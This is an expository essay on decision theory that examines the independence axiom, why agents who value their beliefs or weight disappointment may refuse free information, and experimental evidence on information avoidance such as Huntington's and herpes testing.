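Suppose a scholar wants to know which of sixteen equally likely people wrote an anonymous pamphlet. Nothing depends on the answer, but each halving of the list is worth $1,000 to her, so narrowing it to two people is worth $3,000 and finding the author is worth $4,000. Like the person with the covered coin, she values information by how much it reduces entropy, but here entropy is measured in halvings. She also hates a wasted search, so she gives double weight to any result that is worth less to her than the search as a whole, as in Gul's model of disappointment.

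A library has a 25% chance of finding a box of papers. If it does, she can look at one of two documents, a watermarked page or a signed letter. The page is certain to narrow the list to two. The letter has an 80% chance of being legible. If it is legible, she learns who the author is, and otherwise she learns nothing. Whether the library finds the box and whether the letter is legible are independent of who wrote the pamphlet.

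| | Watermarked page | Signed letter |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the search for the box | $429 | $444 |
| Value once the library has found the box | $3,000 | $2,667 |

Before the search, she would rather plan to read the letter, but once the library has found the box, she would rather look at the page. These are the same Allais-type preferences that the model of disappointment produced, except that the prizes are belief states instead of money.

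The librarian now offers to reserve the letter for her in advance, for a non-refundable fee of $10. If she is sophisticated, she knows that without a reservation she will ask for the page, so refusing the offer is worth $429 and accepting it is worth $434. She therefore pays $10 for a 20% chance of learning who wrote the pamphlet, which she could have had for free by asking for the letter when the box turned up.

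The scholar can't defend herself as the hopeful woman did, because her $10 didn't buy hope, calm or knowledge. She learns nothing about the author when the library finds the box, so the belief she cares about doesn't change. She pays only because she ranks the same two documents differently before and after the discovery.

She can give the same replies as someone with Allais preferences about money. She can be resolute and ask for the letter, even though by then she would rather see the page. Or she can follow Machina and say that the 75% chance that there would be no box still matters after the library has found it, but she would then have to explain why. If Gustafsson's objections to these replies succeed, her preferences are irrational, but not because she values beliefs. An agent who cared only about money and weighted disappointment in the same way would also pay the $10.

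The scholar can also avoid being exploited by counting each disappointment when it happens. She would first work out what each document will be worth to her once the library has found the box, $3,000 for the page and $2,667 for the letter, and then work backwards. A 25% chance of the page is still worth $429 to her, but a 25% chance of the letter is worth only $381, because she could be disappointed at either stage. She now prefers the page both before and after the search, so she has no reason to reserve the letter. She satisfies two-stage independence but violates reduction. She would still pay up to about $15 to swap her chance of seeing the page for a 20% chance of learning the author's name, if she heard the result all at once. But this time she would be paying to avoid a possible second disappointment.

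## Is it irrational to refuse free information?

A dealer can't exploit the woman who pays to keep her test result sealed, because she gets the hope she pays for. Many decision theorists would still call her irrational, since they think nobody has a reason to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known argument for this in 1967. Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) points out that the logician Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey also had a version in a note he never published, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

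### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can choose among several acts now, or first learn the answer to a question and then choose among the same acts. Let P(e) be the probability that the answer is e, and let EU(a|e) be the expected utility of act a given that answer. Choosing now is worth

max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a|e),

and learning first is worth

Σ P(e) × (max over a of EU(a|e)).

Learning the answer before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Whatever the answer is, the best act given that answer is at least as good as the act she would have chosen now, so the same holds on average over the answers. Learning first is strictly better if some possible answer would make her prefer a different act. The value of a decision problem is convex in her probabilities for the same reason.

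Pettigrew's everyday example is checking the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 40%. A walk with the umbrella has a utility of 7 in any weather, and a walk without it has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Without a forecast, the walker takes the umbrella, because her expected utility is 7 with it and 6 without it. Now suppose she can hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, in wet and dry weather alike. She takes the umbrella if it predicts rain and leaves it at home if it predicts dry weather. There is an 8% chance that she leaves the umbrella at home and it rains, which lowers her utility by 7, and a 48% chance that she leaves it at home and it stays dry, which raises her utility by 3. Her expected utility therefore rises from 7 to 7.88.

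### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to maximise expected utility, and looking must cost her nothing. The proof also relies on some less obvious assumptions:

- She is certain that she will update on the answer as a Bayesian. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent who is unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. For example, if the walker thought there was more than a 32% chance that she would take the forecast for its opposite and act on it, she would do better not to listen.
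- Her probabilities are precise. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.
- Looking is not itself evidence about what the acts will bring. In one of the counterexamples given by Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that you would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that you wouldn't. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which you now expect to pay 50 cents.
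- Looking doesn't change what any act is worth in any state.

The last assumption matters most for agents that value beliefs. Schwarz illustrates it with a case adapted from Bradley and Steele. You can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel because of the suspense. Someone offers to tell you first who the villain is. If you accept, you will prefer the biography, so it is reasonable to decline.

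According to Schwarz, the proof goes wrong here because it leaves out part of what you would learn. The novel is still enjoyable if the butler did it, since someone had to have done it, but it is spoiled if you *know* the butler did it. When you find out who the villain is, you learn both that the butler did it and that you know he did, and only the second affects your enjoyment. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that reading a novel without knowing the ending is a different act from reading it when you know. That would save the theorem, but only because the informed agent would no longer have the same acts to choose from.

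### How violating independence leads to refusal

An agent can also refuse information that would affect only her choice. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that this happens to anyone who violates independence but satisfies the other three axioms. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers the mixture of A with C to the mixture of B with C. She has to pick one of the two mixtures, and a draw decides whether she gets C. Before picking, she can learn the result of the draw for free.

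1. If she looks and finds that she won't get C, she is choosing between A and B, so she takes B.
2. If she looks and finds that she will get C, she has nothing left to choose.
3. Looking therefore gives her B with probability p and C otherwise, which is the mixture she likes less.
4. If she doesn't look, she picks the mixture of A with C.

So she declines to look. An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent, because the draw only tells her whether her choice counts. Wakker concludes that an agent who never declines free information must satisfy independence. Good's theorem shows the converse, that expected utility maximisers never have reason to decline free information.

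The Allais choices are an example. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) considers someone who, before choosing, can learn whether her ticket is among the eleven on which the gambles differ. If it is, both pairs of gambles come down to the same choice, so the news must reverse her preference in one pair, and when choosing in that pair she would rather not know.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits such preferences. It uses the same rank-dependent formula as Alaoui's general model, where w(p) is the weight on a chance p of doing at least so well. With w(p) = p², the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose the walker chooses this way. The umbrella is still worth 7 to her. If she hears the forecast, she will follow it, because after a prediction of dry weather, going without the umbrella is worth 10 × (6/7)² = 7.35. But as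 seen from before the forecast, following it is worth only

7 × 0.92² + 3 × 0.48² = 6.62.

So she covers her ears. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which makes it rational to do something that turns out worse. The chance of being led to a better act always makes up for this risk for someone who maximises expected utility, but not for the cautious walker.

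Wakker assumes only that the walker can foresee her later choice, not that she would now endorse it, which makes the walker a sophisticated chooser. A resolute walker could listen to the forecast and still take the umbrella as planned, so the information would do her no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that resolute choice restores the rule against refusing information, though "somewhat trivially".

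The result also depends on which information is offered. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, imagines that a separate die decides each mixture. If the agent likes C best, she may want to see both dice, because she can then pick a mixture that gives her C whenever either die does. Wakker agreed in his reply that the claim is only that every violator will refuse information in *some* situation. He also conceded that there is something trivial in observing that an agent prefers, beforehand, to act on the preferences she has beforehand. Someone who thinks the Allais choices are reasonable can also accept the refusal, as a way to keep the agent's later self from upsetting a good plan.

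One signal is more informative than another if we could produce the second by adding noise to the first. The statistician David Blackwell proved that an expected utility maximiser who cares only about outcomes does at least as well with the more informative signal, whatever decision she faces. The economist Ronald Hilton dropped the independence axiom in *Failure of Blackwell's Theorem under Machina's generalization of expected-utility analysis* (1990). According to Wakker's reply, Hilton found that some of the agents whose indifference curves fan out are averse to information, which limits where Blackwell's theorem applies. The theorem fails for the cautious walker, who would rather hear a forecast made by tossing a coin, which she could ignore, than one that is right 80% of the time.

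### The medical test

The hopeful woman refuses information for a different reason. Suppose she has even odds of being healthy and can take a free, perfect test. Her hope is worth k√p, where p is her probability of being healthy and k measures how much hope matters to her. She can also have a treatment that relieves the symptoms without curing the illness. She gains g from the treatment if she is ill and loses g if she is healthy, so at even odds she expects no net gain from it without the test.

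Without the test, she goes untreated and her prospects are worth k√0.5 = 0.707k. If she takes the test, there is an even chance that she finds out she is healthy, which is worth k, and an even chance that she finds out she is ill and gets the treatment, which is worth g. She refuses the test if

0.5k + 0.5g < 0.707k, that is, if g < (√2 − 1)k ≈ 0.41k.

She still satisfies two-stage independence. The test costs no money, but it reduces the value she gets from hope by 0.207k. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because taking the test changes her hope as well as her choice of action.

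If she is more likely to be healthy than ill, the threshold for g is k√p/(1+√p). It is 0.49k at a 90% chance of health and always stays below 0.5k. She becomes slightly harder to persuade as her chance of being healthy rises, because she has more hope to lose if the news is bad.

She may also accept a worse test after refusing a better one. Suppose g is 0.3k, and she can instead take the imperfect gene test from earlier, which comes out positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of other women. She takes the treatment if the test is positive, so she has a 45% chance of being ill and treated and a 10% chance of being healthy and treated. The treatment is therefore worth 0.35g to her on average.

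| | Hope | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.707k | 0 | 0.707k |
| Imperfect test | 0.659k | 0.105k | 0.764k |
| Perfect test | 0.500k | 0.150k | 0.650k |

She would be happy for the laboratory to add noise to the perfect test until it was only as informative as the imperfect one. So an agent can fail to prefer a more informative signal without violating two-stage independence, and we can't tell from a refusal which kind of agent we are dealing with.

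We could find out by offering to let someone else look. Suppose a doctor reads the result of the perfect test and gives the woman either the treatment or a placebo, without her being able to tell which. She keeps all her hope and gains 0.5g on average, so she accepts. Now suppose a housemate listens to the forecast and packs the cautious walker's bag as the walker would have packed it after hearing the forecast herself. The walker still refuses, because she objects to the plan of following the forecast, whoever hears it.

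### Is hope a good enough reason?

Wakker wants normative theories to imply that free information is always welcome. But he accepts that people may have good reasons to decline it in practice, such as avoiding responsibility or saving effort, and thinks the modeller should include these reasons in the description of the problem. He is less clear about fear. He gives fear of the truth as an example of an irrational reason in one place, but lists fear of unfavourable information among the good reasons in another.

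The economist David Kelsey challenged Wakker on this in the 1989 commentaries. Kelsey imagines that he may have a gene that will kill him at around 40. Even if the result of a test wouldn't affect anything he could do, he might decline it because he doesn't want to spend the next few years knowing he is going to die. Wakker's argument seems to require that declining be irrational, which Kelsey doubts. Wakker replied that people should be indifferent to the test if neither it nor the knowledge affects any future action or utility, but he suspected that the utilities do change in Kelsey's example.

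That answer gives up most of the case against the hopeful woman. If years of dread count as a loss of utility, the information isn't free, and neither Good nor Wakker has an objection to her refusing it. Wakker saw that this could make his argument look circular, because a defender can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that something else must have changed. He suggested reading his paper less as a defence of independence than as a proposal for setting up decision problems. Alaoui reaches a similar position from the other side of the debate, arguing that a preference for ignorance doesn't contradict the principle that information can't have negative value, because that principle was about a different set of prizes.

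Not every wish to keep a belief justifies refusing information. Kelsey also describes a man with a ticket in a lottery of several stages, whose overall odds of winning equal his lucky number. He declines to hear the result of the first stage because it would change the odds. Kelsey thinks a normative theory can reasonably exclude this behaviour. Formally, the man is like the patient with the gene, since both would lose a belief state they value. If we excuse only one of them, we are judging what is worth caring about, as Broome's rule for redescribing outcomes requires.

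Even when hope is worth having, refusing a test can be a mistake if the person misjudges how much hope or treatment is worth. The woman should refuse only if hope matters to her about 2.4 times as much as the treatment would. This is plausible for Huntington's disease, which has no cure, so g may be close to zero. It's much less plausible for an illness that doctors can treat well if they find it early, because g then includes years of life, while k covers only the pleasure of hoping until the symptoms appear. A patient who refuses a test for such an illness has probably misjudged k or g, or ignored g.

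The calculation also leaves out the effects on other people. Alaoui mentions people who choose not to learn about working conditions at the companies they buy from. Their ignorance may suit them, but it harms the workers. We can criticise these customers as selfish without finding fault with their reasoning.

Another criticism is that someone who avoids evidence fails as an inquirer, even if she gets what she wants. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit Buchak with this distinction between instrumental and epistemic rationality. It would let a defender of cautious choice accept the walker's refusal as a way of pursuing her goals but still fault it as inquiry. The same criticism applies to the hopeful woman, who turns down a perfect test that would raise her expected logarithmic score from −0.693 to 0. But there can't be a duty to improve one's accuracy about everything. Campbell-Moore and Salow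 note that some questions are worth more than others, which is why scientists don't count blades of grass. The woman could reply that she is entitled to leave the question of her own death alone, even though it isn't trivial.

Campbell-Moore and Salow go on to argue that the epistemic criticism fails for some agents. If it is rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes when pursuing money, they see no reason why it shouldn't be when pursuing accuracy. Evidence can lead you away from the truth, so a sufficiently cautious inquirer may do better, by her own standards, to avoid it. This is harder to show than Wakker's result, because the accuracy of an agent's later beliefs depends on her present probabilities, so one can't simply replace money with accuracy in the Allais choices. They leave open whether avoiding evidence is sometimes fine or this kind of caution is irrational. Their argument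 doesn't justify the hopeful woman's refusal of the perfect test, which would leave her certain of the truth whatever the result. Even the most cautious inquirer would take that test, so the woman has to defend her refusal by how much she values hope.

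## What do experiments show about people?

The hopeful woman is fictional, but many real people turn down tests like hers. This is well documented for Huntington's disease. Someone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill, usually between 30 and 50. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone carries it.

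### Declining a perfect test

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk of Huntington disease and were untested when they joined the study. About 7% took the genetic test over ten years, including about 5% who took it before showing any symptoms. The laboratory work cost $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres require might double that. There is no cure, but the result can still be useful. For example, people who were sure they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't.

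Participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the gene, and an examiner scored their symptoms. As symptoms raised the true chance from about 50% to nearly 100%, the average estimate rose only from 40% to just over 50%. Even among people with unmistakable symptoms, 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene. Untested people mostly made the same choices about work, money and children as people who were sure they did not carry it.

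These people don't seem to be the Bayesians that most models of hope assume. Oster and colleagues suggest that someone who remains untested can in effect choose what to believe, perhaps by ignoring symptoms, but then has to act on that belief. Let being healthy be worth 1 and being ill but prepared be worth 0. Being ill and unprepared lowers utility by Ω, and δ is the weight on looking forward to the future. A woman with a risk r of illness can tell herself that she is healthy and enjoy the full δ. A test would end this pleasure if she is ill, but would also let her prepare. If the test costs C, it is worth

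r(Ω − δ) − C,

as long as r is not so high that she would start preparing without a test. Suppose Ω is 0.5, δ is 0.45 and C is 0.03. She declines the test at a 50% risk, where it is worth −0.005, and takes it at an 80% risk, where it is worth 0.01. This fits the data, in which people with worse symptoms were more likely to take the test.

The hopeful woman who values a chance p of health at k√p would do the opposite. At even odds of being healthy, she would want the test only if g, the value of having the right treatment, were above 0.41k. If her chance of being healthy fell to 10%, she would take the treatment if she weren't tested. She would want the test only if g were above 2.16k. The data therefore count against people being Bayesians who value hope this way, though another function might fit better.

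Part of the explanation may be medical, because Huntington's disease can impair people's awareness of their own condition (*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*). Oster and colleagues reply that people with fairly mild symptoms also failed to adjust their estimates, and that confusion wouldn't consistently make people too hopeful.

Testing is more common when doctors can do something about the result. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of about 60% for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for colon cancer among people with a family history of cancer. But price and inconvenience don't explain every refusal. In *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*, a field experiment in China, some people avoided a disease test even when it was free and took no effort.

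None of these refusals can show that someone violates one-stage independence, since a gene test concerns only two hidden states and people prefer a better chance of health. Refusing a test needn't violate reduction either, if the person doesn't hold the beliefs that the evidence supports. For example, a woman who has convinced herself that she is healthy expects to learn nothing from a test.

### Paying not to know

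To find out whether people dislike the information itself, an experimenter has to remove the other reasons for declining it. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered 194 people, mostly students, tests for HSV-1, the herpes virus that usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which causes genital herpes. WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014) reports that the students saw graphic pictures so that they would know which was worse. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014), all of them had their blood drawn, so no one could avoid the needle by refusing a test.

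The same people also received two sealed envelopes. One had a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other a 10% chance of containing $100. They could open each envelope immediately or about half an hour later, at the end of the session, and knowing sooner was of no use to them. The table shows how many gave up money to get the timing they preferred.

| | Amount given up | To find out | To avoid finding out |
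|---|---|---|---|
| HSV-1 test | $10 | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| HSV-2 test | $10 | 25.3% | 11.9% |
| $10 envelope, opened early | 50 cents | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| $100 envelope, opened early | 50 cents | 42.8% | 24.7% |

Some subjects avoided the herpes tests, but this was uncommon, and more people paid to take each test than to avoid it. Twenty-three people avoided the test for HSV-2, the worse disease, and 13 avoided the test for HSV-1, although subjects thought they were much less likely to have HSV-2 (10% on average, against 34% for HSV-1). According to the abstract of *Fantasy and Dread*, subjects were three times more likely to avoid the HSV-2 test, but in the full sample the ratio is less than two to one.

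The envelopes are better evidence against reduction, because most people paid either to look early or to wait when the prize was larger, although no one could use the information. With the larger prize, more people paid to look and fewer paid to wait. The prize seems to have changed some people's preferences, since fixed tastes for or against early news should have made both groups more willing to pay as the prize grew. It is puzzling, though, that 35.6% paid to leave the small envelope closed, because it was worth only $1 on average and they gave up half of that to wait half an hour.

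In a third experiment, people decided when they would take a test for a fictional disease with a milder and a more severe form. They rated their fear of the milder form at 4.4 out of 7 and their fear of the more severe form at 6.1. But for both forms, 58% sought the test, about a quarter delayed it and about 15% avoided it. Some people delayed more for the more severe form, but hypothetical choices like these are weak evidence of dread.

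### Early or late, good news or bad

Experimenters can vary the information people receive while keeping the prizes and their probabilities the same. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) described the same kind of uncertainty either as a two-stage lottery or as information about an outcome that had already been determined. People preferred to wait in the first version and to find out early in the second, and in both they paid to get the timing they preferred.

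Nielsen's result is hard to reconcile with any model that ranks two-stage lotteries by their probabilities and prizes, whichever independence axiom it keeps, because the two descriptions can have identical probabilities and prizes. The difference might arise because people are curious about facts but not about events that haven't happened yet. Diecidue, Langer and colleagues tested this explanation in *Timing and skewness of information revelation* and ruled it out. In a later experiment, they found that people preferred early information under both descriptions, so Nielsen's result may depend on details of the set-up.

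Other studies vary whether a signal is better at revealing good news or bad news. Suppose you have an even chance of winning a prize. One signal has a 20% chance of raising your chance of winning to 90%, and otherwise lowers it to 40%. Another has a 20% chance of lowering it to 10%, and otherwise raises it to 60%. With either signal, your chance of winning averages 50% and has the same variance, but the first signal is *positively skewed*, meaning that the larger of its two possible changes is good news.

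These signals are mirror images, so an agent who values certainty equally in either direction, such as one who wants a good logarithmic score, is indifferent between them. The woman who values hope at √p prefers the positively skewed signal (an expected value of 0.696, against 0.683 for the other), though she would rather have no signal at all (0.707). A preference for positive skew at even odds therefore suggests that people care which way their beliefs move, and not just how accurate or certain those beliefs are.

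*Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) reports that Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2017) found that people usually prefer positively skewed signals, and more strongly when they are more likely to win. This violates reduction but is compatible with both forms of independence. The description matters here too, since in *Timing and Skewness of Information Revelation* people preferred positive skew when choosing a source of information but symmetric news when choosing a two-stage lottery.

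Feelings about a belief may also depend on how much someone thinks about it. Zarate-Pina reports that in a 2016 study by Falk and Zimmermann, people facing a possible loss preferred to hear the outcome later if they had something to distract them in the meantime. If a distraction makes the same probability easier to live with, a function of the probability alone can't fully describe how people feel about it. Hope can also make people want to wait for good news. In a 2014 study by Kocher and colleagues, a large minority strictly preferred a ticket for a later draw of a real state lottery to one for an earlier draw.

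### In one piece or several

Dillenberger's theorem links the Allais choices to a dislike of gradual news. Dillenberger cites experiments in which people were more averse to risk when they saw it resolve gradually. Zarate-Pina tested the dislike directly in an online experiment in which students each made 20 choices between two lotteries. In the simplest lottery, one ball drawn from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 determined whether the student won. In the gradual version, a first ball showed whether the deciding ball would come from the lower or higher 50 numbers. For example, if 30 of the lower 50 numbers and 20 of the higher 50 were winners, the first ball would move the chance of winning from 50% to either 60% or 40%.

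Most students strictly preferred to learn everything at once, whether their overall chance of winning was 10%, 50% or 90%. Strict preferences were more common in these choices than in choices between early and late news. This supports Dillenberger's approach of dropping one-stage independence while assuming that people don't care whether news arrives early or late.

Another group of students faced an urn with 100 extra balls whose numbers neither they nor the experimenter knew. Economists call such unknown probabilities *ambiguity*. Most students in this group preferred gradual news when the chance of winning was low, but most disliked it when the chance was medium or high. Zarate-Pina concludes that none of the study's models of ambiguity can explain this change.

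Other results conflict with the idea that people dislike gradual news, even when the probabilities are known. Nielsen found no evidence of this dislike under either description. In a 2015 experiment by Zimmermann, about half the participants preferred to get their information spread over a week. Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024), in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, found that most people resolved an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once. Standard models treat these cases alike. Lee and colleagues suggest that people care about the process of taking in information, so we can't infer their taste for gradual news directly from their choices.

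### Reduction or independence

Some experiments test reduction without involving hope or dread. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy compared people's choices among two-stage lotteries with their choices under ambiguity. The two are related because we can think of an urn with unknown contents as a two-stage lottery, where the first draw determines the contents and the second picks a ball. Someone who multiplies out the probabilities has no reason to avoid such an urn if red and black are equally likely overall. In Halevy's data, the people who reduced two-stage lotteries were almost exactly those who didn't mind ambiguity.

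*Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* found a much weaker link between failing to reduce two-stage lotteries and attitudes to ambiguity. Most of the people who didn't mind ambiguity failed to reduce the lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them still had a preference for or against ambiguity. Everyone in this last group came from the more mathematically able part of the sample. Failing to reduce these lotteries is therefore common but distinct from disliking unknown odds.

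*Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* compared two-stage lotteries with one-stage lotteries that have the same final probabilities, and also found violations of reduction. Expected utility described the choices less well than a rank-dependent formula that can treat the two kinds of lottery differently. On this evidence, people violate one-stage independence as well as reduction.

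The way experimenters pay people complicates these tests. They usually ask many questions and then pay for one picked at random, which turns the session into a two-stage lottery. Someone who satisfies two-stage independence answers each question as if it were the only one, but someone who satisfies reduction may not. Suppose such a person prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the first choice has only a one-in-four chance of counting, and she gets nothing otherwise, she treats it as the second and picks the chance of $4,000. Experimenters who use this method are assuming two-stage independence, so they can't easily test it. The main test in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* used this method, which may partly explain the violations reported there.

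Violations of reduction also don't always show that people value their beliefs. When both draws take place within minutes, people have little time to hope or worry in between, and some may multiply the probabilities incorrectly. The person who pays to delay a medical result also violates reduction, but showing her the correct arithmetic wouldn't change her mind.

### When the chooser never learns the result

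If people know they will learn the result, it is hard to separate what they feel about their beliefs from what they will feel about the outcome. Prenatal tests for Huntington's disease come close to removing this problem, since a parent who declines one may never learn the result. Alaoui cites a 1993 study by Adam and colleagues that found little demand for these tests, and a 2002 study by Simpson and colleagues that found significantly less demand for them than for tests of the parents themselves. But a prenatal test carries a small risk of miscarriage and may force parents to decide whether to end the pregnancy. Parents also worry that people will treat the child differently. Any of these could explain the lower demand, even if parents have no preference for remaining in doubt.

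A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* proposed a cleaner test, the Allais choice about a gift to charity, and asked whether anyone had run such a study. The person who replied didn't know of one, but tried a smaller version in which a friend receives the money, with prizes of $10 and $50 in place of one and five million, and reported taking the gamble in both choices. This satisfies independence, but it is weak evidence that the person always does, because under expected utility the safe option is better only if $50 is less than 1.1 times as good as $10, which hardly anyone believes. The test would be more sensitive if the larger prize were only about 10% better than the smaller one.

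A full experiment would offer the choices to two groups and tell only one of them what the charity received. If only that group made the Allais choices, disappointment would be a likely explanation. If both groups made them equally often, people might like being certain that they have helped, or they might care about the charity's chances in themselves. Choice experiments cannot easily separate these two motives, because a person who understands the lottery she is choosing also knows its odds.

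### Why choices don't settle what is rational

An experiment may show that most people violate an axiom without showing that they are right to do so. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that the axiom is too strong, partly on the grounds that many theories of choice relax it. Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that two of these theories, the original rank-dependent theory and prospect theory, describe how people choose, not how they should. Another commenter asked whether anyone had actually exploited people who make the Allais choices. The commenter argued that if these people could be exploited, their choices would not be evidence that violating the axiom is rational.

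We also need to know why someone made a choice before we can judge it, and she may have several reasons. Of the 25 people who gave up $10 to avoid a herpes test and answered a follow-up question, 15 said they would like to know whether they had the virus. Of the ten who said they wouldn't, nine mentioned stress or anxiety, but five also worried that other people would find out, and three worried that insurers would. Someone who fears gossip or higher premiums is protecting her ordinary interests, and expected utility theory can describe her without including her beliefs in the outcomes.

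## What does a modeller gain by assuming the axiom?

Many people violate independence in experiments, but a modeller may still want to assume it, because it makes agents much easier to describe.

One advantage is that the axiom lets a modeller separate an agent's beliefs from her values. If a patient maximises expected utility, her doctor can supply the probabilities and she can supply the utilities. When a new study changes the probabilities, the doctor can work out which treatment she would now prefer without asking her again. This doesn't work for the woman whose dread is half the probability of a mild disease plus the square root of the probability of a severe one. She would accept a rise of 20 percentage points in her chance of the mild disease to reduce her chance of the severe one from 1% to zero, but a rise of only about 2 points to reduce it from 25% to 24%. The doctor can therefore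 infer little about one of these choices from her answer about the other.

The axiom's linear formula also lets a modeller measure utilities with a few questions, but other simple formulas make measurement easier too. If the doctor knew the general form of the woman's dread, he could use a single trade between mild and severe risks to work out how much weight she gives to each.

The axiom is harder to replace when plans are long. Suppose a doctor chooses one of two drugs every month for ten months, and sees each month whether the patient has improved. A complete plan specifies which drug to give after every possible series of results. That requires 1,023 choices, so there are 2 to the power of 1,023 possible plans, a number with 308 digits. A doctor who maximises expected utility can instead start with the last month, find the better drug after each possible history of drugs and results,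 and record the expected utility it gives. He uses those values to choose in the ninth month, and works back to the first in the same way. The whole procedure takes about 350,000 comparisons. It works because a better continuation after one history improves the whole plan, whatever would have happened after the others. If that is false, the best drug after one result may depend on what he would have given after another, and he may have to compare whole plans.

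The shortcut needs only two-stage independence. The person who dislikes not knowing how a coin has landed violates one-stage independence, but a modeller can still plan for her by working backwards from the end.

### Utilities for small changes

Much of expected utility theory survives without independence, as Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed. All he requires is that preferences be *smooth*, which means that a small enough change in the probabilities has an almost linear effect on value. Let p₀ be the probabilities in the present lottery and p those in a lottery close to it. Then

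V(p) − V(p₀) ≈ Σ [p(x) − p₀(x)] U(x; p₀).

The function U(x; p₀) is the *local utility* of outcome x. It ranks small changes from p₀ as an ordinary utility function would, but it may differ at another starting point. We used the same idea for belief states in the test for whether someone who doesn't average V over her beliefs always likes information.

For the person with the covered coin, whose V is minus entropy, the local utility of each side is the logarithm of its current probability, plus a constant that makes no difference. If she is 80% sure of heads, heads has a local utility of −0.223 and tails −1.609, so for small changes in probability she behaves like someone who prefers heads to tails by 1.386. If she is 20% sure of heads, the utilities swap and she behaves like someone who prefers tails.

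| Change in her probability of heads | Gain according to local utility | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 81% | 0.0139 | 0.0142 |
| From 80% to 90% | 0.139 | 0.175 |

The second change is ten times as large as the first, but the error is more than a hundred times as large.

In the triangle of lotteries, smooth indifference curves may bend, but a short enough piece of any curve looks straight. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, draws the parallel indifference lines of an expected utility maximiser touching such a curve at one point. He analyses a large change by moving from one lottery to the other in many small steps, using the local utility function at each step, and adding up the gains. So if every local utility function gives more money a higher utility, the agent always prefers a lottery that improves the chances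 of getting more. If every local utility function is concave, the agent dislikes any increase in risk that leaves the average payoff unchanged. The corresponding theorems of expected utility theory are the special case in which all the local utility functions are the same.

Machina's simplest example beyond the linear case values a lottery at the average of one function, R, plus half the square of the average of another, S. The local utility of an outcome x is R(x) + S(x) × (the average of S). The rest of the lottery affects what x is worth only through that average, so the modeller has to measure two functions instead of one, which is still manageable. But local utility doesn't restore the shortcut for long plans, since the choice in one branch can still depend on the other branches.

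Smoothness is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption* shows that Machina's smoothness condition implies people buy full insurance only if each extra dollar of cover costs no more than it pays out on average. Someone who gives double weight to disappointing outcomes, as in Gul's model, breaks this rule. Suppose she has a 10% chance of losing $100. The risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of $18.18, so she would buy full cover for $15, although the average loss is $10. Her indifference curves have a corner at certainty. Minus entropy isn't smooth at certainty either, because the local utility of tails falls without limit as an agent becomes sure of heads.

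### Straight lines

In the discussion of *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, Benelliott compared independence with geometry, where a desk's edge is only nearly straight. kilobug took the comparison to mean that independence doesn't strictly hold in the real world. Benelliott disagreed, arguing that the axiom is exactly true of identical outcomes, just as all right angles are exactly equal even though nothing in the world has a perfect one. The approximation is in treating two outcomes as identical. On this view, when a model predicts badly, the modeller should re-examine the outcomes and keep the axiom.

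Kilobug asked how anyone could measure the size of the error. Benelliott thought this was a special case of the problem of finding out what our utilities are, and offered only a rule of thumb. The expected value of perfect information is an exact measure for agents who merely have to act before they know the truth. But if agents value their beliefs, the modeller has to know how V curves, which he had hoped to avoid measuring. Benelliott also said that independence isn't much use for its own sake, and matters mostly because it leads to expected utility theory when combined with the other axioms.

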